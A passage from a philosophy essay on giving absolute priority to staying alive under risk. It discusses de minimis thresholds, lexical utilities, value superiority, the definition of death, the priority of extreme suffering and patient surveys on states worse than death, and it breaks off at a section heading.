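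Huemer thinks that tolerating no risk makes a theory absurdly demanding, because almost any act could end in almost any disaster. In a shorter version of the argument in his newsletter, Fake Nous, he concludes that "no one can do anything." This overstates the problem for a life-first agent. A rule against every act with some chance of death would forbid everything, but the agent has a preference, not a rule, and can always choose the least dangerous option, though they will be uncomfortable much more often than they need to be. Chad Lee-Stronach makes a similar point about lexical theories in general in *Morality Under Risk* (2018), since expected value theory recommends the best available option even when all of them are bad.

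Huemer objects that the certainty-only answer makes the priority pointless. Almost nothing is certain. Even someone who falls out of an aeroplane has some chance of surviving, so a priority that applied only to certain death would never affect a real decision.

But a preference about sure outcomes can also restrict which risks an agent accepts. The agent who valued death at −1,000,000 refused a one-in-a-million risk however much agony it would end. In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Seth Lazar and Lee-Stronach use orthodox expected utility theory to defend absolute moral priorities. Smith illustrates their approach with headaches that each add less disutility than the last, so that no number of them is as bad as a death. He objects that this values people's wellbeing unequally, because the tenth person's headache counts for less than the first person's. The objection is weaker when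 one person has all the headaches and is deciding how much each extra one should influence their own choices. However, such an agent still puts life first only when outcomes are certain.

A moral rule against intentionally ending life is easier to apply when there is risk. People who drive to the pharmacy don't intend to die, so they haven't broken the rule even if the drive kills them. Huemer doubts that rules about intention escape his argument. He mentions the worry that people can't be completely sure of their unconscious intentions, but allows that a rule could cover only conscious ones. He thinks a rule against intentionally harming the innocent has a more serious problem, because it leaves open how sure one must be that someone is innocent. A rule about one's own life doesn't raise that question.

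### Lee-Stronach's rule for ignoring small risks

Lee-Stronach thinks lexical theories can handle risk, and he divides the case against them into three problems. In the Permissiveness Problem, every option ties because every option has some chance of an infinitely bad outcome. Utilities with two parts solve this, as they did for the patient with the burst appendix. In the Low Risk Problem, which Smith calls the problem of risk, a negligible chance of violating the priority is enough to rule out an otherwise excellent option. In the Agglomeration Problem, a theory has contradictory implications depending on whether the agent considers several risks separately or together.

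Lee-Stronach answers the Low Risk Problem by ignoring sufficiently improbable outcomes. Risk managers call such a cut-off a *de minimis* threshold. Critics object that any number would be arbitrary. He replies that the threshold can vary with the situation, and that the right one is whichever would have the best results, by the theory's own standards, if the agent followed it as a rule. A safety official who investigated every wild conspiracy theory would make slow and bad decisions, so ignoring such theories protects the public better. How much to ignore depends on the stakes, the quality of the information and the time available.

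One of his own examples shows a danger in this, since an improbable outcome may be bad enough to be worth considering. An official is deciding whether to raise a speed limit, and gives public safety absolute priority over the satisfaction of passengers. Raising the limit carries a 0.1 per cent chance that pedestrians will be careless, with a loss of 1,000 units of safety. Keeping it carries a 45 per cent chance of carelessness, but with a loss of only 2 units. The expected losses are 1 and 0.9 units, so the official should keep the limit. Lee-Stronach presents this as a case in which critics would want the official to disregard the 0.1 per cent chance. But if the units are deaths, disregarding it leads the official to raise the limit and so increase the expected number of deaths.

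The rule helps a life-first agent with a headache even less. Ignoring some remote dangers can help such an agent survive, because worrying about meteorites could distract them from an oncoming bus. But on Lee-Stronach's account, lesser values such as relief from a headache can only break ties between thresholds that serve survival equally well. If the agent has already noticed that the drive is slightly dangerous and has all afternoon to decide, ignoring the danger doesn't help them survive, and the headache can't justify ignoring it.

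Smith gives a different reason for ignoring tiny risks, which he thinks may apply even to an agent with unlimited time. Anyone who considers the risk of a fatal crash when deciding whether to buy painkillers turns the choice into a life-or-death decision, in which a headache counts for nothing. That explains why most people are right to ignore the crash, but a strict life-first agent would reply that buying painkillers really is a life-or-death decision.

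### A thousand small risks

Suppose that an agent with severe chronic pain ignores any risk of death below one in a million. Each day they can drive to a clinic for a treatment that stops the pain until the next morning, and each trip adds a risk of 0.9 in a million. They ignore that risk and go. After 1,000 trips, or about two years and nine months, the probability that one of the trips would have killed them is

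1 − (1 − 0.0000009)^1000 ≈ 0.0009,

or about 9 in 10,000. That is 900 times the threshold. If the clinic had offered the whole course of treatment as a package, the agent would have had to refuse it, however bad the pain. But the package contains the same trips, with the same danger and the same relief.

Huemer objects that thresholds violate a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. Under this principle, if each of two acts is appropriate whether or not you do the other, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude acts that interfere with each other. For example, cutting either the red wire or the blue wire might defuse a bomb, while cutting both sets it off.

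Thresholds also cause trouble with precautions. Suppose two painful treatments would each lower the agent's risk of death by 0.9 in a million. Each alone makes too small a difference to count, so the agent should refuse both. Together they lower the risk by 1.8 in a million, so the agent should accept both, however painful they are. In Huemer's own example, a donor chooses between helping the poor and supporting two struggling artists, each of whom is slightly too unlikely to produce a masterpiece for the chance to count.

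A defender could apply the threshold to the whole sequence of acts, so that the agent may take small risks only until their total reaches the limit. Huemer replies that a large society could then hardly punish anyone, because over millions of trials the courts are almost certain to convict an innocent person. He adds that the standard of proof might come to depend on which jurors had sat on earlier trials. An agent concerned only with their own survival doesn't have to decide whose acts to add together, but faces other problems. With a lifetime limit of one in a million, the patient could visit the clinic only once. With a limit of one in a thousand, they could make about 1,100 trips, after which even agony would not justify another, although the earlier trips might all have been for headaches. The agent must also decide whether the total includes dangers they didn't choose, such as disease.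 If it does, a mortal agent has exceeded the limit before making any choice.

H. Orri Stefánsson and Björn Lundgren reject such thresholds altogether. They argue (2020) that a threshold either leads people to ignore things they shouldn't, even the sure death of a person, or is unusable by ordinary people with limited time and information. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), they add that a threshold must apply either locally or globally, and that both cause problems. In the clinic case, applying it locally means judging each trip alone, which puts no limit on the total risk. Applying it globally means judging all the trips together, which patients can't do without knowing how many they will make.

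Agents without thresholds avoid the contradiction, whether or not they put life first. Anyone who ranks the possible combinations of acts consistently will obey Huemer's principle. If two trips are at least as good as the second trip alone, and the second trip alone is at least as good as staying at home, then by transitivity two trips are at least as good as staying at home. Huemer recommends the orthodox approach, which gives death a finite disutility. An agent who follows it can accept all 1,000 trips. A strict life-first agent refuses them all and spends those two years and nine months in severe pain to avoid a risk of 9 in 10,000.

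### Ignoring what would be abnormal

A threshold also makes decisions depend on how an agent describes the possible outcomes. In Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, someone wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls, and half of those have blue asbestos and half brown. With a threshold of one in 15,000, the risk of releasing asbestos is too big to ignore. But the risks of releasing blue and brown asbestos are each one in 20,000, so someone who lists them separately may ignore both and start drilling.

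Describing outcomes more finely gives more information, but it can also push every outcome below the threshold for being ignored. Smith imagines a pile of ten million pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. If each pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million. An agent who ignores probabilities below one in five million then ignores the ten ways of being poisoned and the 9,999,990 ways of being cured, and has no outcomes left to evaluate. Lee-Stronach avoids this by ignoring an outcome only if it is far less probable than the most likely one, so at least one outcome always remains. But Smith proves that dividing the outcomes further can still change which ones the agent ignores.

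Smith traces the difficulty to the fact that a risk can be divided into parts small enough to ignore. If someone has an 80 per cent chance of catching a disease during an hour in a quarantine ward, their chance of catching it in any given second is tiny, and an agent who ignored the risk in each second would ignore the risk of the whole hour. He therefore proposes to judge whether an outcome is negligible by how *abnormal* it would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car dies on the way to the pharmacy, something must have gone wrong, such as the brakes failing or the driver fainting. If someone takes a pill at random from a pile and gets a poisoned one, the outcome needs no special explanation, because every pill was equally likely to be picked.

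Smith gives outcomes that need no special explanation an abnormality of 0, and gives higher whole numbers to outcomes that need more. An agent may ignore any outcome above some chosen number. It then calculates expected utilities for the rest using ordinary probabilities. If an outcome can happen in several ways, it is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of them, so an agent can't make asbestos negligible by dividing it into blue and brown asbestos. At least one outcome always remains. Smith also proves that beyond a certain point, describing outcomes more finely makes no difference.

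A life-first agent who adopts this method can drive to the pharmacy, and can have an anaesthetic if it would kill them only through something like a faulty machine. They no longer hold the strict life-first preference under risk, since they accept a small added chance of death for relief. But they would still refuse a pill from the jar with one lethal pill in a billion, as many of the French researchers did. The usual objection is that people who refuse such gambles cross the street for a few dollars. Smith calls the comparison specious, because being hit by a car would need an explanation and drawing the lethal pill would not.

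For someone who mainly wants to stay alive, though, this distinction is hard to defend. Suppose the agent has a headache and the other pills in the jar are painkillers. Smith's theory allows them to refuse the jar and drive to the pharmacy, although the drive is a hundred times as likely to kill them. Dying from a brake failure is no better for them than dying from an unlucky draw. The theory is more attractive as an account of how to treat other people. Smith finds it deeply objectionable to put an innocent person through a lottery with a small chance of death, however many tickets it has, and many people would agree.

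Smith himself describes a case in which abnormality seems to be the wrong guide. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested each support carefully, so each failure would be abnormal. A collapse is no less abnormal than the failure of a single support, so the theory may allow someone to move in without considering the possibility of a collapse. But if each support has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is about 18 per cent. Smith leaves this problem open. The 1,000 trips to the clinic raise a similar problem. Smith's method avoids the contradiction between judging the trips separately and judging them together, but only by allowing the agent to ignore the total risk as well as the risk of each trip.

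### Objections to abnormality and Smith's reply

Lundgren and Stefánsson object that Smith's theory permits choices that are worse in some circumstances and better in none. Suppose two painkillers work equally well, but one would kill anyone with an extremely abnormal condition. An agent who ignores that possibility regards the painkillers as equally good and may take either. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, suggests that an agent could break such ties with the full calculation, which includes the ignored outcomes. The agent must then take the safer painkiller. But this works only for exact ties. If the dangerous painkiller tastes slightly better, the theory still permits it, and someone who puts life first should find that worrying.

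Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that some abnormal dangers are easy to prevent. Conditions such as Addison's disease are abnormal but treatable, and the early stages of Lyme disease may have no clear symptoms. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably ignore Lyme disease when booking a holiday. A rash or a bite would make the disease less abnormal, so they might have to consider it. This reply answers the objection in the holiday case, but it is less convincing if a doctor offers the same person a free and painless test for a fatal disease, since a theory that lets them ignore the disease gives them no reason to take the test.

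Their remaining objection is that the worst dangers are often the most abnormal. Very high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release, are rarer and more harmful than ordinary levels. Smith answers that a low average doesn't make a high reading abnormal in his sense, although a clean test result would. He accepts that his theory sometimes allows people to ignore extreme outcomes, and thinks it should. For example, one route to the shops might pass closer to diplomatic buildings, slightly raising the chance of a crash that injures an envoy, wrecks a negotiation and starts a nuclear war. Smith thinks shoppers should still be free to choose by distance and price.

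### The precautionary principle

Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel have recommended a utility function very close to the life-first agent's for public policy. They start from the precautionary principle. In the version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration, it holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* describes how they turn this into a decision rule. They use the agent's two-part utility, with catastrophe in place of death, so policymakers should consider ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties.

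Bartha and DesRoches defend the model partly on practical grounds. In some high-stakes decisions, nobody knows the probabilities and utilities well enough for a standard calculation, but a simple rule that puts avoiding catastrophe first may still give a usable answer. In others, no realistic benefit would be worth the realistic risk, so treating the priority as absolute does no harm. Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that avoiding catastrophe has this kind of priority, but he accepts that the model may often be useful.

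These practical reasons apply much better to rare, dangerous decisions than to daily life. If one policy clearly makes a catastrophe more likely than another, ranking them by that likelihood is a reasonable start. But driving to the pharmacy to treat a headache adds only a tiny risk and has an obvious benefit, and hardly anyone would follow the same rule and stay home.

Stefánsson's main criticism is about the threshold for catastrophe. He imagines a government deciding whether to lock down the economy during an epidemic. It counts a certain number of patients in intensive care as catastrophic, and its experts predict at most one fewer than that without a lockdown. A large economic gain can therefore justify staying open. Then the least trustworthy expert arrives late and predicts one more patient, which would reach the threshold. Because this expert might be right, no economic gain can now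 justify staying open, even though one patient seems far too small a difference to have that effect.

Making the boundary vague leads to other problems. If one extra patient never clearly turns an acceptable number into a catastrophe, a small economic gain might justify each extra patient. After enough steps the number is clearly catastrophic, and the government should prefer the situation it started from, so its preferences form a cycle. Stefánsson argues that if the model avoids both this cycle and the sharp boundary, it will sometimes forbid every option, including locking down and staying open.

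Stefánsson grants that an absolute priority may make sense for harms that don't come in degrees. His example is human extinction, where narrowly escaping could differ in kind from not escaping. A person's death fits this description better than a number of patients does, so this criticism is weaker against the life-first agent than against a health ministry. It still applies if the agent's priority is to reach a certain age or to survive a certain number of months.

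### When relief also prolongs life

An absolute priority may be less strange in practice if pursuing the higher goal usually requires pursuing lower ones too. Magnus Vinding (2022) argues this in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* about a different priority, that preventing extreme suffering always comes before preventing mild suffering. Huemer had suggested that such views would require us to devote all our resources to a narrow range of activities. Vinding replies that reducing extreme suffering takes knowledge in many fields, good institutions and cooperation, so people who care only about extreme suffering still have reason to support a wide range of work. Easing apparently mild suffering can also serve the higher goal, because someone who seems only slightly unhappy may be in agony.

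By the same reasoning, the life-first agent can live more normally than the opening examples suggest. They need sleep, exercise, money and other people to stay alive for long, and a person who sits at home avoiding every hazard may well die sooner. If they can't tell whether an evening with friends makes them more or less likely to die, and the evidence is balanced, they can go because they would enjoy it.

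Ignoring differences in risk below some threshold would change this. Vinding warns against rounding small probabilities down to zero. In his example, we can help either a billion small creatures, each with a 10 per cent chance of being able to suffer extremely, or a million larger ones, each with a 51 per cent chance. Helping the small creatures covers about 200 times as many expected sufferers, which we would miss if we rounded 10 per cent down to zero. A life-first agent with such a threshold likewise ignores both the small survival benefits of comfort and its small dangers. The agent can then choose comfort for its own sake, which the strict agent can do only when the options carry equal risk of death.

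Pain relief tests how far Vinding's point goes. People with broken ribs often breathe shallowly because deep breaths hurt, and this makes pneumonia more likely. Suppose a painkiller has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fatal reaction but lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia by one in ten thousand. The life-first agent would take it, as almost anyone would. Now suppose this dose lets the patient breathe properly but leaves them in considerable pain, and a stronger dose would stop the pain but add a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of death. Most patients would want the stronger dose. The agent would take the weaker one, because the extra pain relief wouldn't lower their risk of death.

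## The boundary between alive and dead, and the rival priority of extreme suffering

The life-first agent's scale of values has a sudden jump, because any difference in the risk of death outweighs any difference in pain. A critic can ask where the jump falls, and whether anything changes enough at that point to justify it.

### Why there must be a jump

In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) distinguish strong from weak superiority. One good is *strongly* superior to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other. It is *weakly* superior if some number of units of it is better than any number of units of the other. For example, if one day with an old friend is better than any number of ice creams, time with the friend is strongly superior to ice cream. If enough ice creams could outweigh one day, but no number could outweigh a whole summer,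 time with the friend is only weakly superior.

Now take a finite list of goods, the first of which is weakly superior to the last. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that some good on the list must be weakly superior to the one directly after it, as long as the ranking of all collections of these goods is complete and transitive. The core of the proof involves three goods, A, B and C, where A is weakly superior to C:

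1. Some number of As, say a hundred, is better than any number of Cs.
2. If those hundred As are also better than any number of Bs, then A is weakly superior to B.
3. If they aren't, completeness guarantees that some number of Bs, say a thousand, is at least as good as the hundred As.
4. By transitivity, the thousand Bs are then better than any number of Cs, so B is weakly superior to C.

For a longer list, we can apply this argument to the first, second and last goods. If there is no jump between the first two, the second is weakly superior to the last, so we can drop the first and repeat the argument. We must find a jump by the time only two goods remain.

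Refusing to compare some of the goods doesn't help much. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that transitivity alone leads to a similar result. If no number of the last good is better than a certain number of the first, then the same is true of some two neighbours on the list.

The jump can be milder than it sounds. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg had claimed that if the two ends of such a list are radically different in value, two neighbours must be too. In *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give a counterexample with three goods worth 5, 3 and 2, where each extra copy of a good adds half as much as the copy before. Any number of copies of the third good is worth less than 4, so one copy of the first is better than all of them. But three copies of the second good are worth 5.25, more than one copy of the first, and three copies of the third are worth 3.5, more than one copy of the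 second. Each good is therefore only weakly superior to the next, not strongly superior. For example, two copies of the first are worth 7.5, while any number of copies of the second is worth less than 6.

This works only because each extra copy adds less. Suppose instead that replacing a part of a whole with something better always improves the whole, whatever else it contains. (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this condition Independence, but it concerns parts of a whole, not lotteries.) Weak superiority then becomes strong superiority, so one unit of some good on the list must outweigh any number of units of its neighbour. The life-first agent's lexical pairs satisfy this condition because both numbers in a pair are additive, so for this agent some good on the list is strongly superior to its neighbour.

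### A list on which life fades

Suppose the agent puts length of life first. Consider a list that begins with an extra day of life, followed by relief from a day of the worst possible agony, then relief from a day of very slightly milder agony, and so on down to relief from a pinprick. The agent values the extra day above any amount of relief from pinpricks, so the list must contain a jump, where one item is worth more than any amount of the next. The defender can put the jump at the first step, between living for another day and feeling better on a day one already has. These differ in kind, because people can't feel relief, or anything else, unless they are alive. The agent then needs no jump on the scale of pain, and can agree that enough pinpricks are worse than a day of torture.

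But a critic can choose a different list, on which life gradually fades. It starts with an extra day of full consciousness, then a day with a slightly worse memory, and continues through advanced dementia to a day in a permanent coma. The last item is an hour's relief from agony before death, with no extra day. This list must also contain a jump, and only its last step crosses the line between being alive and being dead. If the defender puts the jump there, one extra day in a coma is worth any amount of agony beforehand. But hardly anyone values time in a coma, as Nagel observed, and Maecenas surely wasn't praying for it.

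The defender could reply that a person in a permanent coma is already dead in the sense that matters. Whether this is true depends on what death is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes dying as losing the capacity for the activities by which a living thing maintains itself, such as taking in new molecules and shedding old ones. A frozen embryo has stopped these activities but can resume them, so it isn't dead. A living thing can also lose this capacity gradually, so even biological death may be a process with no exact moment.

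Philosophers who accept this account can still disagree about when *we* die, because they disagree about what we are. Animalists think we are human animals, mindists that we are minds, and personists that we are beings with the capacity for self-awareness. Personists usually add that a person survives only as long as certain psychological features do. Severe dementia can destroy many of those features while leaving a mind, so personists may count as dead someone whom mindists count as alive. When the cerebrum is dead but the brain stem still works, as can happen in a persistent vegetative state, the animal is still alive although the mind is gone.

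The law doesn't settle the matter either. American states count a person as dead if their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if their entire brain has. Britain counts a person as dead if their brain stem has permanently stopped working. So a patient on a ventilator whose brain stem has stopped working, but whose cerebrum still shows some activity, could be legally dead in Britain but alive in the United States. Animalists can object to both criteria, because machines can keep a body's vital activities going after the whole brain has failed. Mindists can object that a mind may be gone long before the brain stem fails. Legislators need a workable line for doctors and courts, and any of several might do. But someone who gives death infinite weight needs the right one, since a mistake could mean enduring any amount of agony for nothing, or losing something of infinite importance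 to avoid a minor pain.

### Which property carries the weight

Mere existence can't be what the agent cares about most. Some philosophers, including Fred Feldman, hold that people go on existing for a while after death as corpses. If they are right, someone who wanted above all to exist could get what they want by having their corpse embalmed.

Organic life gives the clearest boundary, but it commits the agent to suffering anything for one more day in a coma. Consciousness is a more natural candidate if it means the *capacity* for consciousness, which sleepers and anaesthetised patients still have. If the boundary depended on time actually spent conscious, the agent would have to stay awake through surgery whenever this was equally safe, and would resent every hour of sleep beyond what their health required. With capacity as the boundary, the jump on the critic's list falls between the last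 day with any awareness and the first day of the coma, so the agent must be willing to undergo any agony for another day of faint, dreamlike awareness without thought.

Others may care most about surviving as the person they are, with their memories, character and attachments. This helps explain why many people dread severe dementia almost as much as death. It also makes the agent's choices depend on unsettled questions in metaphysics. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical machine that separates someone into atoms, stores the atoms, and later reassembles them exactly as they were. The person isn't alive in the meantime, and it is far from obvious that the person who comes out is the one who went in. If they are the same person, they lose at most a minute of life by spending a minute in the machine. If they aren't, the machine kills the person who enters, who should prefer any finite agony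 to using it.

Memory and character also come in degrees, as awareness may, and a lexical agent can handle degrees in two ways.

- The agent can draw a line, so that a day counts fully above it and not at all below it. The line then separates two stages of dementia that no doctor could tell apart, and one extra day just above it outweighs a century just below it.
- The agent can let the left-hand number vary with the degree, for example by giving a day 1 with full mental capacities, 0.5 with half of them and 0 with none. The jump then falls between the last trace of a mind and nothing, which is a less arbitrary place for it. But a painkiller that leaves a patient 1 per cent less alert for a day now costs 0.01 on the left, so the agent must refuse it however bad the pain is.

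Neither is attractive. If each extra day added less than the day before, the jump would be softer, as in the example with 5, 3 and 2. But after a long life, another day would then add so little that the agent would no longer suffer much to get it. So the defender is right that death differs in kind from pain, but the difference is sharpest for bare organic life, which hardly anyone values so highly for its own sake.

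### Putting extreme suffering first

Serenists regard extreme suffering as the worst thing that can happen to someone, and they can give it absolute priority over other bads, such as death and milder pain, and over happiness. The philosopher Simon Knutsson distinguishes priorities between goods, priorities between bads, and priorities of bads over goods, and serenists can hold the last two. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, the philosopher Clark Wolf thinks that pleasure is good in itself but cannot cancel out suffering, because it is not suffering's true opposite.

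Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a priority of this kind from premises that many people find plausible. He compares populations. Let a "tortured" life be one that is extremely bad as a whole, and a "lousy" life one that is only just not worth living. The argument has two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.
- However many happy people we add to a population, adding enough lousy lives along with them makes the result worse than adding nobody.

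Mogensen also assumes that the ranking of populations is complete and transitive, and that adding the same people to two populations never changes which is better.

He first shows that a *single* tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. If it were no worse than a thousand lousy lives, then two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand, three no worse than three thousand, and so on. This would contradict the premise that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy ones. He then imagines adding a billion happy people to the world, along with enough lousy lives to make the addition bad overall. Replacing all the lousy lives with one tortured life makes the addition even worse. The same holds for any number of happy people, however happy they are, so nothing in their lives can make up for one tortured life.

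Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept this. He thinks its biggest problem is that it seems to imply that the end of all sentient life would be good, since the future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. He points out that the threshold could be so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever live a life bad enough to reach it, and that what we should do doesn't follow from a ranking of outcomes alone. Giving up completeness would help little, because a similar conclusion still follows for some larger number of tortured lives.

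Mogensen thinks that anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion must reject one of the main premises. They could accept that enough lousy lives are worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony. Or they could hold that some lives are so good that adding them justifies adding any number of lousy ones. He describes a theory with this second result, which gives each life two numbers. The first measures what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second measures trivial goods and bads. A lousy life's first number is 0, so no number of lousy lives can outweigh an excellent one.

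This argument concerns populations, so it doesn't directly contradict the life-first preference. A tortured life is terrible *as a whole*, but a life with one month of agony and sixty good years needn't be. The happiness that fails to compensate for the tortured life also belongs to other people. Someone could accept Mogensen's conclusion about which lives it would be good to add to the world and still prefer any agony to their own death.

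To apply the argument to one person's choice, we would have to replace lives with days. The premises would then imply that no number of happy days can make up for one day of torture. But a life-first agent would deny that enough lousy days can outweigh any number of happy ones, because they don't regard any day alive as worse than no day at all. The assumption that additions never change a comparison is also less plausible for the days of one life than for the lives of strangers, since a hard day can mean one thing during a recovery and another during a decline.

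### Torture and dust specks

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it would be better for one person to be tortured for fifty years than for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends this claim with a sequence argument. The sequence starts with one person in agony in water at 200 degrees. It would surely be worse for a hundred people to be in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse again for ten thousand to be in water at 199.98. Repeating this step eventually leads to a vast number of people in mildly uncomfortable water. If every step makes things worse, transitivity implies that the last situation is worse than the first.

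This is the theorem of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz in reverse. If no pain on the list is superior to its neighbour, the first can't be superior to the last. Anyone who thinks no number of dust specks is as bad as torture must therefore say that one of these tiny drops in temperature makes a difference that no number of extra people could outweigh.

Bentham's Bulldog then varies how long the pain lasts. Suppose that ten minutes of a certain pain is just bad enough to have absolute priority. The first step replaces it with 100,000 pains of the same intensity that each last one second less, and further steps repeat this until there are vastly many pains lasting one second each. The final step replaces each of these with ten minutes of a very slightly milder pain, just below the threshold. Again, every step seems to make things worse. A defender of the threshold must deny either that lasting far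 longer can make up for an imperceptible drop in intensity, or that 100,000 times as many sufferers can make up for one second less of pain each.

Some readers replied that sudden changes are common in nature. One argued that agony involves a different state of the brain, just as a single gamma ray can knock an electron loose when a trillion low-frequency radio waves cannot. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, answered that water boils because a physical process starts at a certain temperature, whereas morality doesn't work by causes. This answer misses part of the objection. If the feeling itself changed abruptly at some temperature, two adjacent pains on the list would feel very different, and a jump in how bad they are would be less mysterious.

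The abrupt change would have to be enormous, though. Another commenter supposed that the worst level of pain begins after exactly one minute in water at 53°C. The defender of sudden changes would then have to care more about preventing a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that one person spends 60.1 seconds in the water than about sparing eight billion people 59.9 seconds each. The defender said that pain doesn't work like a slider and was still thinking about this case when the exchange moved on.

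A different proposal puts the line where pain becomes so unbearable that the sufferer would do anything to stop it. Bentham's Bulldog objected that whether pain crosses this line may depend on something as trivial as the colour of the light in the room, in which case changing the bulb could matter more than torturing vastly more people.

Other readers appealed to weak superiority, or to the idea that each extra dust speck adds less badness than the one before. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the badness of someone's headache would then depend on how many headaches there are in distant galaxies. This objection is serious when the pains belong to strangers, but it is weaker when they all occur within a single life, as is Smith's complaint about headaches.

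The life-first agent can accept every step of the hot-water argument, because none of the steps involves death. They can treat all pains as differing only in degree, which is an advantage over views that put extreme suffering first. But Bentham's Bulldog also argues that it can't be vague whether something is infinitely bad, and this point applies to the life-first agent too. It does seem vague when a person with worsening dementia stops being the person they were. The agent could answer that they are only reporting a preference, and that preferences can be vague even if badness can't. They would then have no settled answer in some of the cases where their priority matters most.

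### Two orders

An agent who wants to give absolute priority both to staying alive and to avoiding extreme suffering has to decide which comes first. We can describe each option with three numbers: the probability of death, the expected years of extreme suffering, and the expected years of mild suffering. Each number gets a minus sign because less of each is better, and earlier numbers have lexical priority over later ones.

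| Option | Life first: (death, extreme, mild) | Extreme suffering first: (extreme, death, mild) |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty years of mild pain | (0, 0, −50) | (0, 0, −50) |
| One year of extreme suffering | (0, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| A one-in-a-million risk of death, otherwise no pain | (−0.000001, 0, 0) | (0, −0.000001, 0) |

Both agents rank the fifty years of mild pain first. The life-first agent then prefers the year of extreme suffering to the risk of death, while the suffering-first agent prefers the risk, so nobody can hold both rankings.

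An agent might put death and extreme suffering on the same level, for instance by treating certain death as exactly as bad as forty years of extreme suffering. Avoiding either would then take priority over avoiding mild pain, but the two would trade against each other at a finite rate, so forty-one years of extreme suffering would be worse than death. Alternatively, the agent could prefer one option to another only when both orders agree, and would then have no preference between the year of suffering and the tiny risk.

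Swapping two columns turns one ranking into the other, so no purely structural argument can favour either. Both satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and both violate continuity. Both also have absurd consequences when the risks are tiny. The life-first agent refuses an anaesthetic because it carries a tiny risk of death, while the suffering-first agent would rank a painless death above any life with the slightest chance of a minute of extreme suffering, and so above every life that anyone has ever lived, however happy. Hardly anyone believes the latter, which is a good reason to reject the suffering-first ranking.

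Appeals to dreadfulness also support either priority equally well. If the intuition that nothing could be worse than torture is enough to show that preventing torture comes first, then the intuition that nothing could be worse than annihilation is enough to show that preventing death does.

The contrast between a difference in kind and a difference in degree somewhat favours the life-first agent. A suffering-first agent could avoid drawing a line on the scale of pain by treating all suffering as worse than death, but then a pinprick would be worse than dying. So they need a line, and the hot-water argument makes any line look arbitrary. The life-first agent needs a line only on the scale of life, and can place it at the end of organic life if they are willing to value life in a coma.

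Epicurus's premise that only experiences are good or bad in themselves favours prioritising extreme suffering over life, because it counts agony as bad and being dead as neither good nor bad. But it doesn't establish that priority, because it leaves all pains on a single scale and gives no reason to put a minute of agony above a lifetime of aches. The premise is also doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a parent who wants a child to be happy after the child has moved too far away for them ever to be in touch again. If the child is happy, the parent has what they wanted without experiencing it. If this is good for the parent, then death can be bad for someone who wants to live, even though they never experience being dead.

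In practice, pain that seems endless often eases, which is a strong reason to stay alive and look for help. But the standard choice rules out relief, so this reason can't settle which order of priority is right in that case.

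## What people choose, and whether the preference survives the suffering

La Fontaine thought that everyone would rather suffer than die. Doctors and health economists have since asked thousands of people to compare poor health with death, mostly to help decide which treatments are worth having. The answers suggest that most people have a limit to the suffering they would accept to stay alive, and that a minority can't think of one.

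### States that patients rate as worse than death

In 2015 and 2016, Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern asked 180 patients in a Philadelphia hospital to rate various conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". The patients were at least 60 years old and had serious illnesses such as advanced cancer or heart failure. According to Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death*, more than half rated each of incontinence, dependence on a breathing machine, being unable to get out of bed and constant confusion as no better than death. Fewer than 5 per cent thought that using a wheelchair was worse than death, and more than three quarters thought that constant moderate pain was better than death.

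The conditions that patients dreaded most involved losing control of their bodies or minds. The reported results don't include severe pain, so the survey provides little evidence about agony. But anyone who would really rather be dead than incontinent has a limit, probably a low one, on what they would endure to stay alive.

Rubin doubts that the patients' answers are literally true. In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death*, she points out that they considered one problem at a time, which can make people overlook everything else in their lives. Most were also imagining conditions they didn't have, and people often adapt to things they thought they couldn't bear. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* adds that people who call a condition worse than death may not mean that people with it should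 be allowed to die.

These ratings also change. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* describes a study in which 50 older people rated several conditions twice, 5 to 16 months apart. One condition was severe chronic pain that no treatment could control. The ratings were only moderately stable, and someone who called a condition worse than death might consider it better than death six months later.

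Few patients near the end of life say that survival is their first priority. In *Social and clinical determinants of preferences and their achievement*, only four of 138 people receiving palliative care in London, Dublin and New York said extending their lives would matter more than the quality of the time left. But 39 per cent thought the two mattered equally, so the result doesn't show that patients were indifferent to survival.

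### What the time trade-off and the standard gamble measure

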